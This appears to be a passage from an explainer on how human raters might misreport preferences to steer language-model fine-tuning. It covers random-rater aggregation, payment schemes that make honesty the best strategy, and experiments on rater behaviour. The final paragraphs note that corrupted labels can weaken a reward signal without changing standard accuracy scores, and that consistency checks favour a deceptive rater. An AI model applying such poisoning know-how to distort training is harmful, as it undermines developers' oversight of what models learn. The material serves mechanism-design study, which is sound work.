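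Lying about pooled ratings may not help a rater if the model doesn't always choose the highest-scoring answer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities based on their scores. On average, it affects people as if it picked a rater for each question and answered as that rater would. If raters always choose the answer they like better, none of them can gain by lying, because a false rating only makes a worse answer more likely. This holds only if the training questions resemble those the model is used for. Raters whose honest choices are less consistent can still gain by exaggerating, as department A did.

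Letting a random department decide would give each department an average of −1/3, which is better than the median but worse than the honest average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be far greater when a few people have a very strong preference and most have a weak preference for the opposite.

They also calculated the loss from people's real choices in four areas, including 2,387 people's ratings of language model answers. The random-rater rule lost only a limited share of the best possible total, but some people did worse than if the model had chosen between answers at random. They assumed the ratings were honest, so the calculation measures the loss from the rule itself, not the damage done by lies.

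### Charging for influence

When organisations share the cost of training a model, the developer can also charge them for their influence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The developer maximises the groups' total reported value minus a penalty for changing the original model too much.

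Without payments, a group that attaches some value to every answer can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least. Sun and colleagues prevent this by charging each group for the loss its participation causes the others, counting the penalty as part of that loss. These charges are a version of the payments that can make a buyer and a seller honest.

If the departments' utilities were amounts of money, A's exaggeration would raise the model's value to A by 4 but lower its value to B and C by 4 each, so A would have to pay 8 more. Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is a group's best strategy under such payments, whatever the others report. If no answer has a negative value, as they assume, an honest group also never pays more than the model is worth to it. If errors in measuring a group's reward are no larger than ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying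 about its preferences.

To calculate the exact payments, the developer would have to train one additional model for each group, leaving that group out, so ten groups would require ten more models. Sun and colleagues suggest two approximations that need less computation. The developer can use versions of the model saved during training, but then the payments no longer guarantee honesty. Or it can train the additional models only briefly, which preserves the guarantee but may require the developer to pay some groups.

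The researchers tested the payments with Llama 2 7B and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other funny ones. In another, one cared about how faithful summaries were and the other about their general quality. The groups had size ratios of 3:7, 5:5 or 7:3. One group either overstated its size or pretended to dislike what the other liked. Either lie got it a model it valued more, but once it had to pay, it did best in every case by being honest. To save computing time, they chose from a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

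Another approach is to give raters less influence when their feedback turns out to be wrong. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that a standard method of this kind has guarantees only if the raters are truthful. The method also needs a way to tell that a rating was wrong, which may not exist when people disagree about what a good answer is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older payment schemes that can elicit honest opinions even when no correct answer is known.

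### Do raters really do this?

The evidence that raters might misreport their preferences to steer a language model comes from theory and simulations. None of these studies documents a real rater doing so.

People change their behaviour when they know they are training an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account from the researchers' university, WashU. Participants who believed they were training an AI to propose splits held out for fairer offers, even when this cost them money and they would not benefit from the training.

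These participants shaped a model through their choices to promote fairness, not to get more for themselves. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested this more directly in three experiments. Participants could earn more, both immediately and later, by accepting unfair offers and so teaching the AI to accept them. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests they followed their intuitions about fairness instead of calculating what would earn them more.

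Differences between raters are not evidence of lying either. A, B and C disagree even when all three are honest, and the developer needs to know about this disagreement to find a good compromise. Raters may also make mistakes or have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to notice 91% of the cases in which the experimenter had secretly swapped their preferences.

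Such errors can distort training without anyone intending it and can be hard to detect. Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the strength of the reward signal, but the reward model's score on the standard accuracy test barely changed. Checking raters for consistency may catch careless ones, but it would favour a deceiver like A, whose exaggeration makes its choices more consistent.
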